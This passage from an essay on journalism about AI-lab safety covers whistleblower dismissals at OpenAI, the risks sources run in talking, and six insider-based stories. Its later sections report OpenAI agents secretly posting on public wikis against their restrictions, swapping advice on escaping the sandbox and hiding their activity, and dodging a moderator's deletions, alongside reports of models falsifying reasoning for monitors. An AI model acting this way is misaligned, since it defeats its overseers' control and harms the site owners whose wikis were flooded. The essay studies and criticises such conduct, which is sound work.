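Staff behaviour gives some idea of the effect, though a survey would be better evidence. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter did so anonymously. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed openly, gave the company credit for dropping its nondisparagement terms but warned that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was also a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and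 that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

By 2026, however, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Many of them were evidently willing to disagree with the company, at least as part of a group too large to fire.

Trust also depends on what managers do with a warning. Two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited the New York Times. If the account is accurate, the warning reached executives but made no difference.

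### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024, a month before Piper's first article. He gave his version in a long podcast interview, which Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), were poorly protected against foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so.

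OpenAI said it dismissed him mainly because, some months earlier, he had sent outside researchers a different document for comment, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had first removed what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of giving him a warning.

OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The two accounts may be compatible, since sending the document out could have broken a rule and annoyance about the memo could have determined the punishment. Neither side has published the papers that would settle the question.

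### Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

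Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered a week later with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Each also posted a separate account online.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | That was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
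| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |
| Balesni | The letter does not mention one | Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In its statement, which CBS News also carried, the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three had violated "clear policies". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the company told him in person, though not in writing, that METR was the reason.

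According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. Constantin reported that the chats had disappearing messages turned on. Reports differ on what the company thought had leaked. Nolan relayed a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions suspected leaks of model designs.

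The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. But Balesni did share material after editing it, as Aschenbrenner had, so the dispute may partly be about whether material is still confidential once someone has removed the sensitive parts. An employee can judge this carefully and the company may still disagree.

Outsiders still do not know what information was shared, which written rule each researcher broke, or how OpenAI came to examine personal phones. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply appears to be public.

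OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of talking to a reporter. The three denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They said they did not know who the source was and that the leak had damaged their own work.

Reporters often advise sources to use disappearing messages, because a deleted message cannot be used to identify anyone. At OpenAI, using that setting in their Signal chats seems to have counted against the researchers, and it left them with no easy way to prove what they had not sent. That makes the advice awkward for anyone who does want to talk to the press.

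### The effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups "could be next".

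They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. The effect is plausible, though, and it doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were fair, because OpenAI's staff cannot see the evidence either. A researcher who believes the company will conclude that three people broke the rules but won't know which rules, while one who doesn't will conclude that the rules are a pretext, so both have reason to stop answering messages from outside.

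Colleagues faced much the same problem in an earlier dispute in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. An outsider has no good way to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline in such a case, so a reporter should not assume either.

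### The case for strict rules

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its information closely, because foreign intelligence services may want its trade secrets as much as competitors do. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Aschenbrenner, one of the company's safety critics, complained that it protected its secrets too loosely.

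Safety researchers need wide access, which also means their mistakes can do more damage. If a company let each of them decide what was harmless enough to send out, it would have no real control over its secrets. Even a trustworthy outside expert may have a phone that somebody can hack. If the messages disappear, the company cannot find out what it has lost.

OpenAI could also argue that it had provided a legitimate route. It let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the Hugging Face attack, which critics thought was far too short, and on 12 September Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The company can reasonably insist that outsiders see its systems under terms it has agreed to.

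All this supports having strict rules and enforcing them, but it supports the October dismissals only if the rules were clear when the researchers acted. The two sides disagree most about this. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing them during the investigation. Publishing the relevant rules, with their dates, would answer much of the question without revealing any secrets.

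### What silence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a researcher with $2 million of vested equity has left a lab after signing an agreement like OpenAI's old one. She wants to tell a reporter that the lab skipped a safety test. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the lab identifies her and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it tries to enforce the agreement. Contesting that would cost her $200,000 in legal fees. Her lawyer thinks the clause is probably void and gives the lab a 10 percent chance of winning.

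expected cost = chance of being identified × chance of enforcement × (legal fees + chance of losing × equity)

= 0.3 × 0.5 × ($200,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000) = $60,000

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Expected cost of talking |
|---|---|
| The clause is probably void (10% chance of losing) | $60,000 |
| The clause is certainly void (0%) | $30,000 |
| She doesn't trust her lawyer's estimate and fears a 40% chance | $150,000 |
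| The lab has bound itself never to enforce the clause | $0 |

Even a clause that no court would uphold costs her $30,000 on average, because she has to pay to prove that it is void. The newspaper pays her nothing. The risk also feels larger than the average suggests. In the first row, her chance of losing the equity is only 1.5 percent, but if the equity is most of what her family owns, she may refuse to take that chance for any amount of money.

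The old OpenAI terms made such a calculation even harder. A lab that controls share sales can leave a former employee out of the next one, and then she has to sue the lab. Because she could not mention the agreement, she could not safely ask former colleagues whether the company had ever carried out its threat. Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity may well be true, but one would also expect that if the threat had worked.

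The calculation is different for a current employee. Suppose the lab would certainly dismiss him if it identified him as the source, and he would then lose $1.5 million in unvested equity and pay. If the chance of identification is 30 percent, his expected loss from talking is $450,000, before any lawsuit. If only six people opened the test report and the lab checks their phones, the chance might be 80 percent and the expected loss $1.2 million. Abolishing the exit agreements would not reduce this risk, which is roughly what Hilton warned of in 2024.

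A reporter cannot change the lab's contracts but can reduce the chance that a source is identified. Waiting until 60 people have seen the report, or finding a second source in another team, might bring that chance back down from 80 to 30 percent. In this example, the reduction is worth $750,000 to the source, far more than the release from a nondisparagement clause was worth to the researcher who had left.

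## The record so far: stories about AI labs built on insiders and documents

Some people inside AI labs have talked to reporters despite these risks. Six prominent stories from July 2024 to November 2026 show what reporters learned from them. Four are about OpenAI, one is about Meta, and one covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Because all six were published, they can't show how many tips never became stories.

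### Hurried safety tests at OpenAI

The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 contained few examples of actual danger. Its signatories gave reporters little more, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained. Daniel Kokotajlo made one specific allegation in the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged small tests in India that came before a joint safety board's review.

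In July the Washington Post published a more detailed account, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet a May launch date. The testers had one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

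The best confirmation came from a member of the OpenAI team that ran the tests. He agreed that they had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", though he said a week was enough to finish them. He said the team had rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities and agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but promised more time in future. Three months later, Fortune (2024) reported from its own sources that staff had been given nine days for the tests.

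In August 2024 OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, a report on the model's tests. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk overall because of how persuasive its writing could be, and a low risk for cyberattacks and biological weapons. These ratings are consistent with the Post's story, since the staff who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought, which would have mattered more with a more dangerous model.

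On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing further. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a new model, and that one current tester called this "reckless". OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster. The reply is fair as far as it goes, because the number of days alone doesn't show how much testing OpenAI did.

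Two technical criticisms in the same story, both described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, were more informative. One was that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, a version saved during development, instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the two versions were almost identical.

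The other criticism concerned fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised material. Someone who wanted a model's help with a biological weapon might fine-tune it first, so testing only the ordinary version can understate the danger. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions but, according to the Financial Times, had done so only with older, less capable models. Readers could partly check this in the safety report for o3-mini, then a recent model, which gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for anything newer.

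Days after the Financial Times questioned whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment to test fine-tuned models, OpenAI revised the safety policy that contained the commitment. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new policy no longer required those tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI referred it to the new policy. OpenAI had probably begun the revision before the story ran, so the reporting may not have caused it.

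OpenAI's system card for o3, published on 16 April, put the model below the company's threshold for "high" risk. METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had relatively little time to do so. This supports what the eight anonymous sources said about the schedule, although nobody knows whether longer tests would have found anything.

Even insiders can struggle to tell whether their company has broken a safety promise. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard to know what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise and who was responsible.

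### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had worked with Frances Haugen while at the Wall Street Journal, reported on a leaked Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages. It defined what behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). They also let chatbots write false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

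Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. Meta kept other passages that Reuters had raised, and it would not release the revised document.

Meta therefore changed the rules in response to Horwitz's request for comment, before he published anything. Senator Edward Markey later wrote that Meta revised them only after the Reuters report made them public. That is slightly unfair to the company if its own account is right, but on either account Meta acted only once a reporter had the document.

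The leak also allowed Congress to make specific requests. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, cited the rulebook by title and demanded every draft and final version, a list of the products it governed and the company's instructions for enforcing it. If the reporting had described only staff unease, he would have had to ask much vaguer questions.

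The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers and engaged in sexual role-play with them, but its reports did not establish whether this broke Meta's rules. Horwitz's document showed that the rules allowed some of this behaviour even with children, though it did not show how often the chatbots behaved this way.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called documents like this some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave. Such a rulebook may be the closest a reporter can get to the safety analysis that Dominic Gates used in his reporting on Boeing.

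### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had worried about her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

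OpenAI confirmed most of this. It said its abuse-detection systems had identified the account and that it had considered contacting the police, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI refers a user to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and it had not found credible or imminent planning. After the attack, employees gave the police information about the account, The Republic reported. The facts might therefore have come out without the Journal's reporting, though perhaps not the staff debate.

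Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Decoder writes that management decided against calling the police, while Fortune (2026) writes that the staff who had debated it decided not to. If managers overruled a warning, the case resembles Morton Thiokol's on the night before the Challenger launch. If the group misjudged the risk together, the company may need better criteria for calling the police more than braver managers.

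Altman apologised to the town in April, but his apology doesn't establish that a call would have prevented the attack or that the decision was unreasonable at the time. Judging the decision would require knowing how many other users described similar violence that month and how many of them were dangerous. If OpenAI had flagged 1,000 such accounts and one user went on to attack somebody, reporting them all would have sent 999 other people's conversations to the police.

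### Sam Altman in the New Yorker and in court

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Sam Altman in The New Yorker on 6 April 2026. They interviewed Altman repeatedly and spoke to more than 100 people connected with him. They also had the memos that Ilya Sutskever compiled before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Tech Brew reports that "Lying" is the first item in a list of Altman's alleged habits at the start of one memo.

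Farrow and Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found many smaller incidents rather than a single "smoking gun". These included allegations that Altman had deceived directors and executives about safety-testing requirements. Farrow said that Altman acknowledged some problems of this kind, linked them to a wish to please people and said he had changed.

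The easiest safety claim to check would be the one about computing power, because OpenAI could settle it by publishing its usage records. In 2023 the company promised 20 percent of its computing power to the safety team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The New Yorker reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) had already reported, also from sources, that OpenAI never delivered the promised share. The reports support each other, unless both relied on the same former team members. OpenAI had spread its promise over four years, so a small share in the first year didn't necessarily break it, but the company dissolved the team within a year.

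Later that month Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the rival lab xAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. AI Directory reports that Murati also testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't have to go before the company's deployment safety board.

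Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Piedmont Exedra reports that when Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance about it, the expert said a board could not accept such conduct. The expert had to assume that Molo's version was true, so the answer is not evidence that the conduct occurred. Murati's testimony does count as evidence, because she gave it under oath and was in a position to know.

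The court never ruled on her account. On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge had earlier warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Reporters can use the emails, texts and diary entries that became public, but the lawyers chose them to argue about money and control.

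In closing arguments, one of OpenAI's lawyers said that "all the documents corroborate" Altman and none supported Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The lawyer was arguing for a client, but OpenAI had already used documents to contradict Musk's testimony. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* also notes that Musk admitted he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them.

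In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which collects already public material to make sense of OpenAI's history. It draws on more than 200 sources, including statements by dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that news outlets had already reported much of the material.

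Such a collection helps a reporter find an old promise and compare it with what the company did later. It doesn't make any single claim more likely to be true, since several of the articles may share one source. The two groups were also campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business, so they had little reason to collect evidence in its favour.

### Unreleased models that staff think are unsafe

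On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published the most alarming of the six stories, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

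Mills had more than two dozen sources, some outside the companies, but cited no internal documents. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back. Neither company denied in its published reply that staff are worried.

Earlier reports support parts of the story. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the company called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release, so the model's existence doesn't show that Anthropic thought it too dangerous. In September Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that "the more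 senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks spoke on the record, and the remark fits what Mills's anonymous sources said.

It is harder to show that many employees share the fear. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be 0.25% of the staff, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence.

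The story's technical claims need a different kind of proof. Mills doesn't name the models that evaded control, say how often they did so, or describe the tests. A model that escaped once in 1,000 attempts during a test designed to provoke escapes would be a different problem from one that escaped every day in ordinary work. A single test log could show which of these the sources meant.

### Documents and recollections

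| Story | Main evidence | What the company acknowledged | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2024 | Three insiders | One week of tests, "squeezed" | Whether more time would have changed the results |
| Financial Times, 2025 | Eight people, public safety reports | It tested checkpoints, which it called nearly identical to the final models | How much less thorough the tests became |
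| Reuters, 2025 | Internal rulebook | The document was genuine | How often chatbots followed the worst rules |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Accounts of a staff debate | It banned the account and considered calling the police | Who decided against it |
| New Yorker, 2026 | Memos, notes, more than 100 people | Altman acknowledged some of the behaviour | Whether he meant to deceive |
| Axios, 2026 | More than two dozen people | Releases might slow down | Which models, and what they did |

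The stories based on documents held up better than those based on recollections, but by less than one might expect. Meta immediately confirmed its rulebook, and OpenAI had confirmed the exit agreements Vox obtained in 2024. But OpenAI also confirmed the central facts of the Post's and the Journal's stories, which relied on people's accounts. Six stories are too few to calculate a reliable success rate, and editors had presumably dropped the accounts that nobody would support.

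The documents mainly gave reporters more precise evidence. Meta had to defend or withdraw particular sentences, whereas OpenAI could agree that a week was tight and still dispute whether it was too short.

The kind of document a reporter has also matters. Meta's rulebook set the company's policy, so reading it was enough to know what the policy allowed. Sutskever's memos recorded what one executive believed about another. They prove that he held those beliefs in 2023, before anyone was trying to win a lawsuit, but his written account of a conversation can still be wrong. A document the reporter hasn't seen is much weaker evidence than either, as the reported letter to OpenAI's board showed in 2023.

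### Few technical faults, and few labs

Reporters' findings were mostly about conduct and process: a rushed schedule, a permissive rule, a decision not to call the police, and a chief executive's honesty. The Financial Times came closest to exposing a technical fault when it explained why OpenAI's tests might miss a danger, but it didn't show that they had missed one. Axios reported technical failures without the evidence an outside specialist would need to assess them.

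The best-documented technical failure of the period was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. OpenAI, rather than a reporter, announced it (Fortune, 2026). The attack would have been hard to keep quiet because it had a victim outside the company.

Reporters' preference for covering labs' conduct is partly reasonable. One employee can explain a rushed schedule in a single conversation, and a second can confirm it. To explain why a test result is alarming, a reporter may need a file that identifies the source, a specialist to interpret it and access to a model the reporter cannot run. Conduct also matters for safety, because a lab that rushes its tests may miss its own faults. But readers of these six stories would learn much more about how OpenAI makes decisions than about what its models do.

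Five of the six stories are at least partly about OpenAI. None is about Google DeepMind, xAI or a Chinese lab. This partly reflects which stories became prominent, and reporters have covered those companies in other ways. When xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in July 2025, anyone could read the posts, but accounts of how such companies test their unreleased models are much harder to find.

Reporters have also had unusual opportunities to cover OpenAI. Its board publicly fired its chief executive, many of its safety researchers left within a few months, and a co-founder sued it. Google has had no comparable public split over AI safety, and Western reporters covering Chinese labs face additional language and legal barriers. The lack of stories about these labs is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

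### Do leaks mainly serve factions?

People leak for their own reasons, and a reporter can end up serving a source's interests. Amodei and Sutskever both now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Musk was suing it while Farrow and Marantz were reporting. Employees who want to stop the training of new models have a reason to describe the existing ones as frightening. Companies use reporters too. OpenAI told Axios first that it was slowing the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even a story about a model too powerful to release can serve as advertising for the lab.

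Farrow said on the radio programme that close to a dozen government officials, investors and rivals had called with damaging claims about Altman's private life. Musk's intermediaries, some of them paid by him, had circulated dossiers. Farrow and Marantz spent months checking the most serious allegation, found no evidence for it and said so in the article. Farrow argued that such claims had distracted people from the better-supported criticism of Altman's honesty.

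That is a good answer for claims a reporter can check. It also shows that talking to more people doesn't automatically help, since Farrow heard the false allegation from many people who treated it as common knowledge but had apparently heard it from one another.

The reply works less well for documents, because a faction can mislead by sharing genuine ones and withholding the rest. Amodei wrote his notes before he had his own company to promote, which makes a commercial motive less likely. But Sutskever was trying to persuade the board to remove Altman, so he had a strong reason to leave out examples of Altman's candour. A reporter can ask for the complete file and show the criticisms to people on the other side. Farrow and Marantz discussed the criticisms with Altman in more than a dozen conversations during fact-checking.

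A lawsuit can correct for some of this selection because each side can force the other to hand over documents. Musk brought his case as a competitor, but it produced evidence that embarrassed him as well as Altman.

Almost everyone who knows what happens inside a lab has a stake in it, so reporters would lose a great deal if they refused sources with a motive. They can discount a source's interpretation and keep the facts that someone on the other side confirms, as the Post did when a member of OpenAI's testing team confirmed what its sources had said about the week. It is harder to correct for the factions' influence on which labs get attention. When colleagues have fallen out, someone usually has a reason to call a reporter, but a lab whose staff all agree to take the same risk may produce no leaks.

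## Evidence found outside the company: the AI agent incidents of 2026

A lab can leave evidence on other people's computers even if its staff never leak. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of messages on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Four outside researchers found the messages in late August, before OpenAI had publicly mentioned them.

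### What the agents wrote

The researchers think OpenAI gave the agents difficult research questions and let them search the web for answers, but not post anything. The agents found a way to post anyway and used the wiki as a message board, leaving one another answers to timed questions and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline of the agents' activity. The agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and started on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the messages on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week, an average of more than one a minute. By 19 June they had detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began saving copies under names at the end of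 the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

The moderator saw the evidence three months before the public did, and was deleting it. That was a sensible way to treat strange messages on an old website, but it means such evidence can easily disappear before anyone recognises it.

### How the researchers traced the messages to OpenAI

Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit. After the Hugging Face attack in July, she and three colleagues, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, looked for other AI agents on the open web. They had no tip. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website might let an agent leave messages, and its list included early wikis.

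The researchers gave their report to Reuters before publishing it. Seetharaman and Satter described the findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers had counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the messages carried 3,700 different names. The speed of the edits suggested that software had made them, and the technical questions resembled those AI companies use to train and test models.

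It was still unclear whose agents they were. About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link with OpenAI, but anyone can type a name into a wiki. Public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The best clue was that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site at a time when hardly anyone else had a reason to look at it. A prankster who faked the names and rented the servers could not easily have arranged those visits.

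Reports differ on when those visits took place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, while Reuters described visits after the episode. Both may be right, since staff could have visited both before and after the shutdown. If a visit did lead to the shutdown, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June.

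### What the insiders added

The wiki could not show what OpenAI's managers knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's and that company officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier but kept it quiet as executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

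OpenAI said it was "false" that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki did not belong in the report on the Hugging Face attack because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Willison rightly called the denial narrow. OpenAI disputed the claim about its lawyers but did not dispute that officials had known for weeks.

The public traces deserve more confidence than the insiders' accounts. The researchers published their data, so anyone could check what the agents had written, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. For what happened inside the company, readers still have to rely on unnamed people and a partial denial. The evidence is weakest on why officials kept quiet. Reuters wrote that they did so "as" executives grappled with Hugging Face, which could mean "because" or only "while". Three days later, Nolan went further than Reuters, saying that executives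 had pressured employees to keep quiet.

Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up an incident when the evidence was on public websites. But the messages had been there for about two months without anyone outside the company understanding them, so managers may have expected that to continue. Or they may have had a more serious incident to deal with.

Reuters and the researchers refused to show OpenAI the report before publication, and the company complained that it could not respond properly to findings it had not seen. It did see some of the material the day before, since it used its own analysis to dispute an expert's view that the agents had tried to hack the wiki. Withholding the full report stopped OpenAI from announcing the incident first, but it also made it harder for the company to point out a mistake, which might have mattered if the attribution had been wrong.

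### OpenAI's case for not disclosing

On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

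OpenAI said it had in the past treated misalignment as a research question and described it in research publications. SiliconANGLE reports that the company instead treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it had compromised both companies' systems. OpenAI considered the wiki "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

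OpenAI had a point about the missing standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category. American law did not require a report either. Also, if a company published every odd thing its agents did in training, the important cases would be hard to find.

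Even without an industry standard, OpenAI could have apologised to the people whose website its agents had filled with messages. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters on 9 September that the company had not been in touch. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Four researchers then found a similar case by searching old wikis, without OpenAI's help.

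### The search for more sites

The researchers had published their data, so others could use it to look for more messages. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had told his AI agent to search for the names and phrases the OpenAI agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts.

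On 9 September Reuters published a second article by Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, based on the work of six investigators or groups. The investigators had looked for text identical to that on DseWiki, matching user names, and messages about the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Everyone Reuters spoke to put the number of further sites above 10. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

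The article said that the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam, and that Reuters could not verify every claim. Axios added that volunteers could read what the agents had posted on most of the new sites but could not yet say which company had been running the agents.

The six investigations were also not fully independent. Many of the investigators started from the same DseWiki data and searched for the same traces, so all six could have missed sites where the agents used different names and topics. Their agreement that there were more than 10 sites is good evidence of a minimum but little evidence of the true number.

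Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left in public and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quoted the researchers' caution that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database". The statistics were public and almost anyone could obtain a key, so a headline about AI agents breaking into the FBI would have been wrong.

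### What the reporting caused

Several things happened soon after the Reuters stories, but some of them had begun earlier.

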